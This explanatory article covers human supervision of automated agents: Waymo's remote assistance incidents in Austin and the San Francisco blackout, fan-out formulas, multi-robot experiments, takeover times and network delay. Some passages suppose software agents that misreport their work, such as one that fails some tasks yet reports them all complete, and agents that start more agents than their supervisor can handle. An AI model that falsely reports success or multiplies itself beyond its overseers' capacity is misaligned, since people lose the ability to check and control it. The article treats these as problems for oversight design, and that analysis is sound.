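# Human supervisors of automated agents: distance, direct control and accountability

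## What does it mean for a supervisor to be separate from an agent?

Human supervision of automated systems means that a person or an institution oversees machines that do most of their work alone. The supervisor is often somewhere else, such as in an operations centre a thousand miles from a driverless taxi, at a ground station for drones, or at a desk where a program's work appears as a list of finished tasks. The subject grew out of spaceflight and the remote handling of radioactive material, and now covers robotaxis, robots and software that can edit files or make payments.

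An incident in Austin, Texas, shows the parts of such an arrangement. On January 12, 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car's software then sent a question to a person in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, another car passed the bus, the person in Novi answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past with the stop arms still out. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in all, and nobody crashed.

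The robotaxi in this story is the agent, an automated system that carries out a task over several steps without an instruction for each one. Ian Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A supervisor has authority to correct, stop or direct the agent. Here the supervisor is partly the person in Novi and partly Waymo, which decides what that person may do. The answer travelled over a control channel, meaning the accounts, software and network links that carry a supervisor's commands to an agent.

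### From setting a goal to taking the wheel

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan describes a person giving a machine goals, constraints, plans, suggestions and orders. The machine reports what it has finished and where it has run into difficulty, and sends raw sensor data on request. It does the task by combining the person's guidance with its own sensing and intelligence. One command station can serve many machines. The machine need not be far away, since Sheridan models the arrangement on a human boss and subordinate, who may well share an office.

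Supervisory control was first used to deal with time delays in remote work. Around 1945, Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed linked mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical links and closed-circuit television later let the operator sit any distance away, but by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that a time delay badly disrupted this kind of work. Operators could cope by moving a little, waiting to see the result, and moving again. Supervisory control avoids most of that waiting because the machine makes the fast corrections on the spot and the person makes the slower decisions. Sheridan adds that this helps even without a delay, because a distant person may react too slowly to prevent a collision or a dropped object.

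Supervisors vary greatly in how much they do. Those who do the least only give a goal, as when a passenger enters a destination or a manager tells a program to reconcile last month's accounts. Foster points out that such agents generate a course of action that did not exist before somebody stated the goal, so the person who set it may have little idea which steps will follow.

A supervisor who approves steps is more involved. Edward Markey, a US senator, questioned seven firms about their remote staff, and companies including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026) described their practices in letters to him. May Mobility wrote that its assistants can suggest driving choices, or approve choices the vehicle has proposed, when these would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. A software agent that needs a click before it deletes a file works in the same way.

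Waymo relies on people to answer questions from its cars' software. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly placed cones at a construction site. The software sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close, and a person looks and replies. In harder cases, the person can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice.

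A supervisor who watches and interrupts decides when to step in. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO study of uncrewed military vehicles, Draper and van Breda describe an operator who oversees events as the automation triggers them and manages unexpected changes to the mission plan. Robotaxi companies mostly say they do not work like this. Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, do monitor the fleet, but according to Zoox's letter they come "in the loop" only when a car sends a request.

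A supervisor is most involved under direct control, when an authorised person operates the agent step by step. Tesla told the senator that its staff may do this as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

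The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" distinguish these forms by what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An agent waits for a supervisor who is in the loop, as it does for an approval, but carries on until stopped by one who is on the loop. Answering questions fits neither term well. Waymo's software keeps making decisions while it waits for an answer, and the company says it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies, so the assistant is often outside the loop. Nobody is on the loop between requests either, because the assistants are not watching. But at the bus in Austin, the car stood still and moved off after the answer came, which looks much like waiting for approval.

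### Assistance, driving and takeover

Waymo and Aurora insist that remote assistance, where a distant supervisor answers or advises while the agent keeps operating itself, is different from direct control. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that this distinction obscures the human's role, because a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. Waymo had told a Senate committee that the assistant's information is only "one additional input", and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also only one input among many to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a robotaxi asking for help may drop for some tens of seconds from Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, where the car needs no human driver within set conditions,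 to Level 2, where a human is responsible for supervising it. He also points out that a car cannot be legally responsible for anything, which leads to the responsibility gap discussed in "Who answers when a supervised agent causes harm?"

The newsletter Changing Lanes takes the other side and compares the work of Waymo's assistants to air traffic control, because they help with ambiguous situations and never steer. The comparison is loose, since controllers follow their aircraft continuously and Waymo's assistants do not follow cars.

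The companies draw a real distinction about who operates the car. A car that brakes for itself can wait several seconds for an assistant's reply, but a car under direct control can't wait that long for its driver. Koopman has the stronger argument about how much the human's answer matters. Waymo's evidence that its software can refuse advice includes a video in which the car delays taking a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to cross it. In that case, the software had its own evidence against following the advice immediately. At the school bus, the software had requested help with the very fact in doubt, so it had less evidence for rejecting a wrong reply. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people's answers determine what a car does. All seven companies refused to disclose how frequently their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March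 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Remote takeover differs from both because the person who gains control from a distance has no right to it. That person may be an employee exceeding their authority. The same nudge at 5 mph from the same desk can be direct control or takeover, depending on who gave it and with what permission. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reported that Markey's letter to the companies warned that overseas operations may be more open to "physical takeover by hostile actors". The design of the control channel limits what an intruder could gain. Aurora says its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone, including its own staff. Tesla's channel can carry driving commands, so protection against takeover depends more on its logins and speed limits.

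### Four kinds of separation

Most obviously, a supervisor can be in a different place from the agent. A diagram in the handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) shows the operator, joysticks and screens at one site, the robot and its surroundings at another, and barriers between them. Another Austin case shows how such barriers can slow an intervention. In early March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in, worked with them for nearly a minute to switch off the automation, and drove the car into a parking garage. The episode took less than three minutes by Waymo's count, and the ambulance had found another route. Software has the same problem in a milder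 form. An engineer whose agent runs on a client's servers reaches it through a login. If the login fails, she cannot go and unplug the server herself, though someone in the client's machine room can.

Separation in time means that the agent acts faster than the supervisor can respond. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car going 17 mph braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Novi called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb. At that speed a car covers about 7.6 metres per second, and Waymo's staff take "a matter of seconds" to answer a question. Remote advice could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo does not design it for that purpose.

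Public debate has focused on a smaller part of this delay, the time a signal spends in transit. Waymo gives a median one-way time of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office objects to the higher figure and cites research in which 300 milliseconds was enough to make remote driving dangerous. That is a serious objection to direct control, but the extra tenth of a second is minor compared with the time a person needs to look at a scene, understand it and choose an answer. A coding agent's reviewer can fall behind in the same way with almost no network delay, if the agent rewrites forty files while the reviewer is reading the first.

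A supervisor who is separated from an agent in information sees only what reaches the screen. Waymo's assistants can watch and rewind live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, and they also have a 3D picture of what the car perceives. Because that picture comes from the car's own perception, it leaves out any object the software has missed. A manager who reads a software agent's summary ("all invoices processed") and never opens the ledger is separated from the agent in the same way.

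This matters more than physical distance in the school bus case. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence, because Waymo uses staff in the Philippines. The NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan. The assistant was in the same country as the car and on the faster of Waymo's two links, but still gave the wrong answer.

A supervisor is separate in interest when they do not share the agent's task or incentives. A Waymo assistant, for example, has no journey to finish. After an exchange that typically lasts seconds, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request from another car. Waymo told the senator that it measures these workers on correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict, because a careful look takes longer, and Waymo did not say in its letter how it weights them. Similarly, a finance clerk who checks payments prepared by a purchasing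 department's software agent gains nothing from a quick purchase. This makes it easier for the clerk to hold up a strange invoice, but also easier to let an urgent one wait.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the surrounding software that gives it tools and permissions, E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task. The human who approves or interrupts the agent's actions works through H and may be someone other than U. The people who bear the consequences may be neither the supervisor nor U. In the ambulance case, Waymo had delegated the task, its remote staff were the operators, and the patients had no part in the arrangement.

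### What separation buys and what it costs

A supervisor outside the task can judge it without having committed to finishing it. Separation also lets a few people cover many agents, because the supervisors don't have to accompany each one. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 cars per person. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent a spike of requests for confirmation. In a statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo acknowledged a backlog that delayed some responses.

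A supervisor who gains this reach loses some situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around an agent, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At a school bus, that involves noticing the lights and the stop arms, understanding that children are getting on or off and traffic must wait, and expecting that a child may step out from in front of the bus. A driver builds up this awareness on the approach, but an assistant who has not been watching when the question arrives has only a few seconds and a rewind button to catch up. An engineer who gets an approval request at step 60 of a program's task is in a similar position with regard to the first 59 steps. Draper and van Breda list maintaining situation awareness across several vehicles, at a reasonable workload, among the main problems for a single operator.

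Distance alone does not make a supervisor independent. Suppose an agent fails at 5 tasks in every 100 but reports all 100 as complete. A supervisor who reads only the reports will approve all 100, whether they are in the next room or on another continent. The supervisor is physically separate from the agent, but their judgement is not independent because it relies entirely on information from the agent. If the supervisor instead runs a test that catches four in five failures, they will miss one failed task.

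Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, compliance with rules and important side effects using evidence outside the model's own narrative. For a coding agent, that evidence could include test results and a record of the changed lines. They also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A supervisor who has a working button but only the agent's reports to go on has little reason to press it at the right moment. Outside evidence does not guarantee sound judgement. Waymo gives its assistants camera feeds, but the assistant in Novi still wrongly answered "No".

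## How many agents can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Researchers estimate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the supervisor then needs to get it working properly again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates fan-out from how many interaction times fit into one neglect time. If each robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the supervisor can help three others while one works, for a total of four robots.

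The supervisor's time budget gives the same answer. Each agent goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT. In one cycle the supervisor has to serve all N agents for a time IT each, so N × IT cannot exceed NT + IT. Dividing by IT gives the largest possible N:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Interaction time includes working out what situation the agent is in and deciding what to do, as well as giving the command. The agent's performance may keep falling in the meantime. Neglect time depends on the surroundings, since a robot in a cluttered building gets into trouble sooner than one in an empty corridor. It also depends on the designer's threshold for acceptable performance. A stricter threshold means a shorter neglect time and a smaller fan-out, so the number of agents one person can handle depends on how much decline is tolerable.

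A later version of the formula adds waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An agent may wait during an interaction, in a queue while the supervisor serves another agent, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. If the robot in the example waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls from four to three. Queueing time is hard to use in a forecast because it grows with the number of agents, which is what the formula is meant to calculate.

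Both formulas assume that the agents are identical and that their tasks are independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with the rest of the team. For example, a team might have five robots that each need 30 seconds of help. Four can work alone for ten minutes, but the fifth for only one. Serving the other four takes two minutes, so the team fails the check even though the average neglect time is over eight minutes. The formulas also use averages, but two agents can need help at the same time even if both usually work alone for long periods.

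### Experiments with two to eight robots

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas on twelve people, ten of them students. Each person had eight minutes to get objects out of a simulated maze with a team of two, four, six or eight robots. The robots planned their own routes, but the person chose their destinations and had to help them pick things up. The person helped by finding a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for work a real mission might require, such as studying a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when it "blew up" at the end.

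People collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but no more with eight than with six. The gain was only about three objects, although the larger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze. People lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. On balance, the best team size was four to six robots. People also became worse at picking the robot that most needed help as teams grew.

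Neither formula found that range reliably, mainly because neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots had time to spare and kept changing the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Interaction time hardly changed, differing by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. NT/IT + 1 therefore rose with the number of robots a person already had, and it was in the right range only when measured with six or eight. The formula that included waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. A company that tries out two agents per person and staffs a whole fleet from the result could likewise underestimate how many agents each person can supervise.

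*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a second experiment on the same task, with sixteen people who had more practice beforehand. Scores were again best with four to six robots, although some individuals could manage more. Operators given eight could have left two outside the building, but only three people did. The average operator sent more than six robots inside during the first minute, and operators then spent much of the last minute ordering out robots that had not yet picked anything up. The researchers also studied software that recommends which robot to serve next. They concluded that it should guide operators without dictating to them, because small changes in the situation can make its model wrong.

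These studies were small, the sessions were short, and the simulated robots always had exact position data. Crandall and Cummings say the results do not generalise to real robots, so "four to six" is not a rule for drones or taxis. The behaviour of the people supervising eight robots is more worrying for other fields, because it suggests supervisors may not notice when they have taken on too much.

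A person who commands a swarm can supervise well over six robots because they direct groups instead of individual robots. If one instruction sends thirty drones to search a field, the supervisor spends one interaction time on all thirty, and someone who can handle five such groups can supervise 150 drones. But the drones in a group are then no longer independent, so one mistaken instruction misdirects all thirty. If they run into trouble separately, the supervisor has to deal with them one at a time again.

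### Why 43 cars per assistant is a staffing figure

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per assistant. This ratio is far higher than any in these experiments, but it describes how many people Waymo employs for the size of its fleet. Waymo's system sends each request to any free assistant with the right certification, so assistants are not assigned particular cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which could be read to mean that each of them watches 43 cars.

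A fan-out of 43 would require a car's neglect time to be 42 times its interaction time. If requests took a minute each, the average car would have to drive for 42 minutes between them. Waymo publishes neither duration. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company says only that better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. The ratio of 43 is also rough, because it counts parked cars, which need little help, and because the 70 assistants include the team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If each ride led to one request lasting a minute, requests would fill a little over half of the assistants' time.

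The following example, which uses invented request rates and an invented handling time, shows how suddenly such a system can fill up. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, 70 assistants are on duty, and every request takes one minute. The staff can then answer 4,200 requests an hour. If each car sends 0.5 requests an hour, the staff receive 1,500 an hour and are busy 36% of the time. Hardly any car has to wait, because somebody in the pool is almost always free. If each assistant instead handled only their own 43 cars, about a third of the requests would arrive while that assistant was busy with another car.

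Now suppose that each moving car requests help twice an hour. If all 3,000 kept moving, they would send 6,000 requests an hour, 1,800 more than the staff can answer. A queue forms, but waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the moving cars send 4,200 an hour. At that point, only 2,100 cars are moving and about 900 are stopped, 70 of them being helped by an assistant and 830 waiting about 12 minutes each for one. Delays are short below about 1.4 requests per car per hour, but not far above that rate hundreds of cars are stopped in the road.

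The first fan-out formula fits this example well. A car that needs help twice an hour has a neglect time of 30 minutes, so each assistant can keep 31 cars in service. Seventy assistants can therefore keep 2,170 in service, which matches the 2,100 moving cars plus the 70 getting help. The formula with waiting time gives only about three cars per assistant because it counts a car's 12 minutes in the queue as lost time for the assistant too, although the assistant is helping other cars throughout. That may be one reason it gave such low predictions for the maze. A very low result from this formula is better treated as a warning of long waits than as the right number of agents.

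### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area.

Waymo's software treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. In some cases it also asks a person to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal. The people answering took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion.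 The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It had begun to recall cars at about 3 pm, but only because some of its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day, nearly two for every car. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for an assistant. It also counts stops rather than cars, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was wrong to write that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. But the count doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one, and Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

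Some of the longer stops delayed emergency vehicles and public transit. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Stalled cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven of the incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff under-reported such cases because they had more urgent work to do.

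People who phoned Waymo also had to wait in a queue. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor finally contacted Waymo's executives directly. Transport Topics (2025) describes a passenger in a stationary car who gave up on the company's overwhelmed rider support line and walked home.

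Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, traced the backlog to confirmation checks that the company had introduced as a precaution in its early days and that had worked in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff said that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had also been too optimistic. They said they had not stopped the service at once because they wanted passengers to finish their rides.

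At a regulatory conference on January 9, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo at first claimed that its data on stoppages were confidential, but released the total three weeks later.

Waymo's staff now get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals spike. They can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. The company told the city's supervisors that it had also set up a system to prioritize urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. It did not say when it would have more capacity. The city had another traffic breakdown involving Waymo on July 4, 2026, and KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who sponsored the March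 hearing, submitted a letter of inquiry about it.

Critics mostly blamed how the company ran its fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote both maze studies, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

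The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that the queue was handled poorly. He argues that if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers the oldest request first may then release a car that is still blocked by another stalled car, and a system that treats each car as a separate case cannot detect this. Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their connection, and the outage did affect mobile networks. But a flood of requests can only reach the staff if many cars are still connected, so the backlog Waymo described more likely explains most of the delay.

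At the hearing, Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). He is probably right, since the cars were waiting for a free assistant, not for the network. Jain also said that Waymo forecasts demand and can add assistants to match. That does not explain why it had too few on December 20. Mahmood also demanded a workforce that can expand quickly in an emergency, which is harder to answer than his question about location.

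### When many agents need help at once

The worked example shows why a forecast of average demand would have been little use that evening. The same 70 assistants, at one minute per request, can give 4,200 answers an hour. If 829 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and the others still ask once every two hours, the others use about 1,090 of those answers. The remaining answers are enough for the blackout area only if each car there asks less than once every 16 minutes. A taxi can easily meet dark signals more often than that, and the staff would then be overwhelmed even though more than 70% of the fleet was driving normally.

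Planning by averages works when requests are independent, because a busy minute for one car is usually a quiet one for another. In a blackout, all the cars need help for the same reason, so their neglect times shrink together and the pool of assistants that absorbed random peaks has no spare capacity. The queue can then keep growing, because stalled cars hold up other cars, which may need help in turn. The section "What must a supervisor be able to do?" describes a case in Wuhan, China, where many cars also stopped at once.

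With 140 assistants, each car in the blackout area could ask for help about once every seven minutes, but on a normal day those assistants would be idle more than 80% of the time. Reducing the number of requests, as Waymo does when it marks an area as blacked out, is more effective than adding staff. But cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check, at a time when conditions are unusual. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how often the assistants' answers differed from what the software would have done, and Waymo has not published that.

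Other companies describe two more ways to limit demand. Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when necessary. Aurora designs its trucks so that an unanswered request does not affect safety, for example by having the truck pull off the freeway. A truck parked safely off the road can wait an hour for an answer, while a taxi stopped in the middle of an intersection becomes a problem within minutes. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may not count as Level 4.

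### Does the model suit software agents?

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues list software agents alongside robots among the things an operator may have to manage, but they experimented only with simulated robots. The formulas apply to software in principle. For example, a program that works for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 21. Waiting also tends to do less harm with software, because a paused program rarely blocks people or vehicles, though one that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts can do damage.

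Neglect time is harder to measure for software. A robotaxi that cannot proceed stops and signals for help, but a program that is doing the wrong task may continue and report success. A supervisor who measures neglect time as the time until the program requests input may overestimate both neglect time and fan-out, because the program's work may have become unacceptable much earlier.

Interaction time is also a problem, because it grows with the amount of work to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer needs three minutes to get into a task and six more for every hour the agent has worked. For one-hour tasks, the interaction time is nine minutes and the fan-out is 7.7. For ten-hour tasks, they are 63 minutes and 10.5. The fan-out never reaches 11, however long the agents can work alone. More capable agents therefore allow a person to supervise many more of them only if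 checking their work becomes faster or the person checks less of it.

Agents may need help at the same time at least as often as cars do. Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake on the same day, and a changed password can stop all of them at once. If 200 agents each send a request about that password, one person taking two minutes per request needs nearly seven hours to answer them all. If the system detects that all 200 requests have the same cause, a single answer may be enough. The section "What must a supervisor be able to see?" covers the risks of grouping and filtering alerts in this way.

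The number of software agents can also change much faster than the number of cars. Waymo can't add a thousand cars in ten minutes, so it has time to hire and train people as its fleet grows, but a software agent may be able to start more agents by itself. A supervisor with ten agents that each need one minute of help after every 20 minutes of work is busy about half the time. If each agent starts three helpers with the same needs, she soon has 40 agents, almost twice as many as she can serve. The people with eight robots in the maze mostly used all eight even though it hurt their scores, so it would be unwise to rely on her to notice and cut back. A limit on the number of active agents, set in advance and tied to how quickly she is answering, would work roughly like Zoox's practice of taking robotaxis out of service.

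## What happens when a supervisor steps in?

An intervention is a chain of steps, and an early mistake carries through to the end. The fan-out formulas treat each intervention as one block of time. The steps are clear in the case of an automated 40-tonne electric truck that carried goods in north-east England between the logistics firm Vantec and Nissan's car factory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Remote Driver’s Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, timed the remote drivers who looked after it.

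### From the call for help to the return of control

An intervention usually starts with a request from the agent. At some points on the route, the truck's software needed the remote driver to choose "GO" or "NO GO". On other stretches, it could stop the truck and notify the remote driver to take over the driving. An agent can only request help with problems it detects, so a supervisor who waits for requests will miss the others.

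The supervisor then has to notice the call and turn away from what she was doing. She has to build situation awareness before she can make a sound decision, which may be to keep the truck waiting.

A remote supervisor's command has to cross the network, which normally takes a fraction of a second. In case the link fails, the agent needs a safe fallback state that it can enter on its own when it can neither continue nor reach its supervisor. Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull off to the side of the road. The office objects that this assumes a car can get there without guidance, when it may have called for help because it could not work out what to do.

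The agent then carries out the command or, under remote assistance, may reject it. The section "Who else could take control?" covers whether agents should refuse commands.

Finally, control returns to the agent. This is easy after a question, because the software never stopped driving. After direct control, the software must determine where the vehicle is and plan a new route from there. The person also needs confirmation that the software is driving again before she lets go, so that the vehicle is not left without a driver.

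### Out of the loop

People who have been watching a machine do a job are often slow to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a decision. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions.

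Endsley and Kiris list several possible reasons. People may become less vigilant or too trusting, get different feedback from the task, or lose the skill itself (a long-term effect covered in "Does human supervision make automated systems safer?"). Their results pointed mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone planning a route has to compare the alternatives and so knows why she rejected the bridge, but if she watches a program plan it, she may look at the same map and never consider the bridge.

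The experiment also showed that the loss depends heavily on how much control people keep. This suggests letting supervisors make some of the decisions, but each decision takes time, so each supervisor can then oversee fewer agents.

A remote assistant who was not watching an automated car before stepping in has never been in the loop, whereas a driver inside it has at least felt it slow down. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the usual categories of automated driving overlook this person, who is in charge of a vehicle without being in it. More video does not always help. In experiments for her thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people had worse situation awareness when she added a rear-view feed to the front camera.

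### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements come from drivers inside the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. It counted takeover time from the alert, or from the event on the road if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

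The standard deviation between group averages was 1.45 seconds, but individuals vary more. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some participants could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are found among these outliers. Groups with slower averages also had a wider spread, so a situation that delays the typical driver by a second may delay the slowest drivers by several.

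Takeover times vary partly because some drivers had more time than others. The average of nearly 20 seconds comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Across the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A slow takeover may therefore mean that the driver could not act sooner or saw no reason to.

Other differences are more useful to a designer. In direct comparisons, holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. They were also about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though few studies tested this.

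Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The review found no agreement on a single takeover time for every situation. A review published by the UK government gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds.

None of these figures include the extra time a driver may need to perceive the situation after taking control. A driver who brakes after two seconds may not yet have seen the cyclist on the left. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) cites eye-movement studies in which drivers needed more time to perceive everything relevant after they had taken control. A short takeover time can therefore reflect either skill or haste.

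Some of the few measurements of remote supervisors in real operation come from the delivery truck. Li and colleagues compared the same remote drivers when they were watching the truck continuously and when they were reading on a tablet. On average, the drivers first moved or spoke after 2.9 seconds when watching and 8.2 seconds when reading. They reached a decision or began to drive after 6.1 seconds when watching and 10.3 seconds when reading.

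The study reports these averages without a spread, and few fully trained remote drivers were available for it. Part of the delay was the time it took to put the tablet down. Oddly, drivers who had been reading took only 2.1 seconds to decide after their first response, while those who had been watching took 3.2. The readers may have studied the screens before they moved, or they may have felt late and rushed. The timings are not enough to tell which.

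Remote assistants are more like the readers than the watchers, since they are doing something else when each request arrives. A ten-second delay matters little for a truck that has already stopped, but a vehicle still moving at 10 mph would travel 46 metres in the time the readers took to decide.

### What network delay adds

The network adds its own delay to these human times. The seven companies questioned by Senator Markey gave his office very different answers about it:

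| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Tesla and Aurora | – | – |

Motional's figures probably differ by direction because video from a car contains far more data than a command to it. Tesla gave no figure, which is the most important gap in the table because Tesla lets its staff steer, and delay is most dangerous when a person is steering.

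A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back. If each takes 250 milliseconds, the round trip is half a second. At 10 mph, the highest speed at which Tesla allows remote driving, a car covers about 2.2 metres in that time, before counting the driver's reaction time. In one experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, people needed 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. With that reaction time, the car travels another 3.9 metres, for a total of about 6 metres before it begins to brake. With May Mobility's worst-case delay in both directions, the car would travel 4.5 metres during the round trip alone, although that company's assistants do not steer.

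Delay impairs steering as well as braking. According to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, it makes remote drivers misjudge the vehicle's position and heading, especially in curves, and they have to work harder to compensate. The paper reports these risks at delays as short as 150 to 250 milliseconds, which still occur on modern mobile networks.

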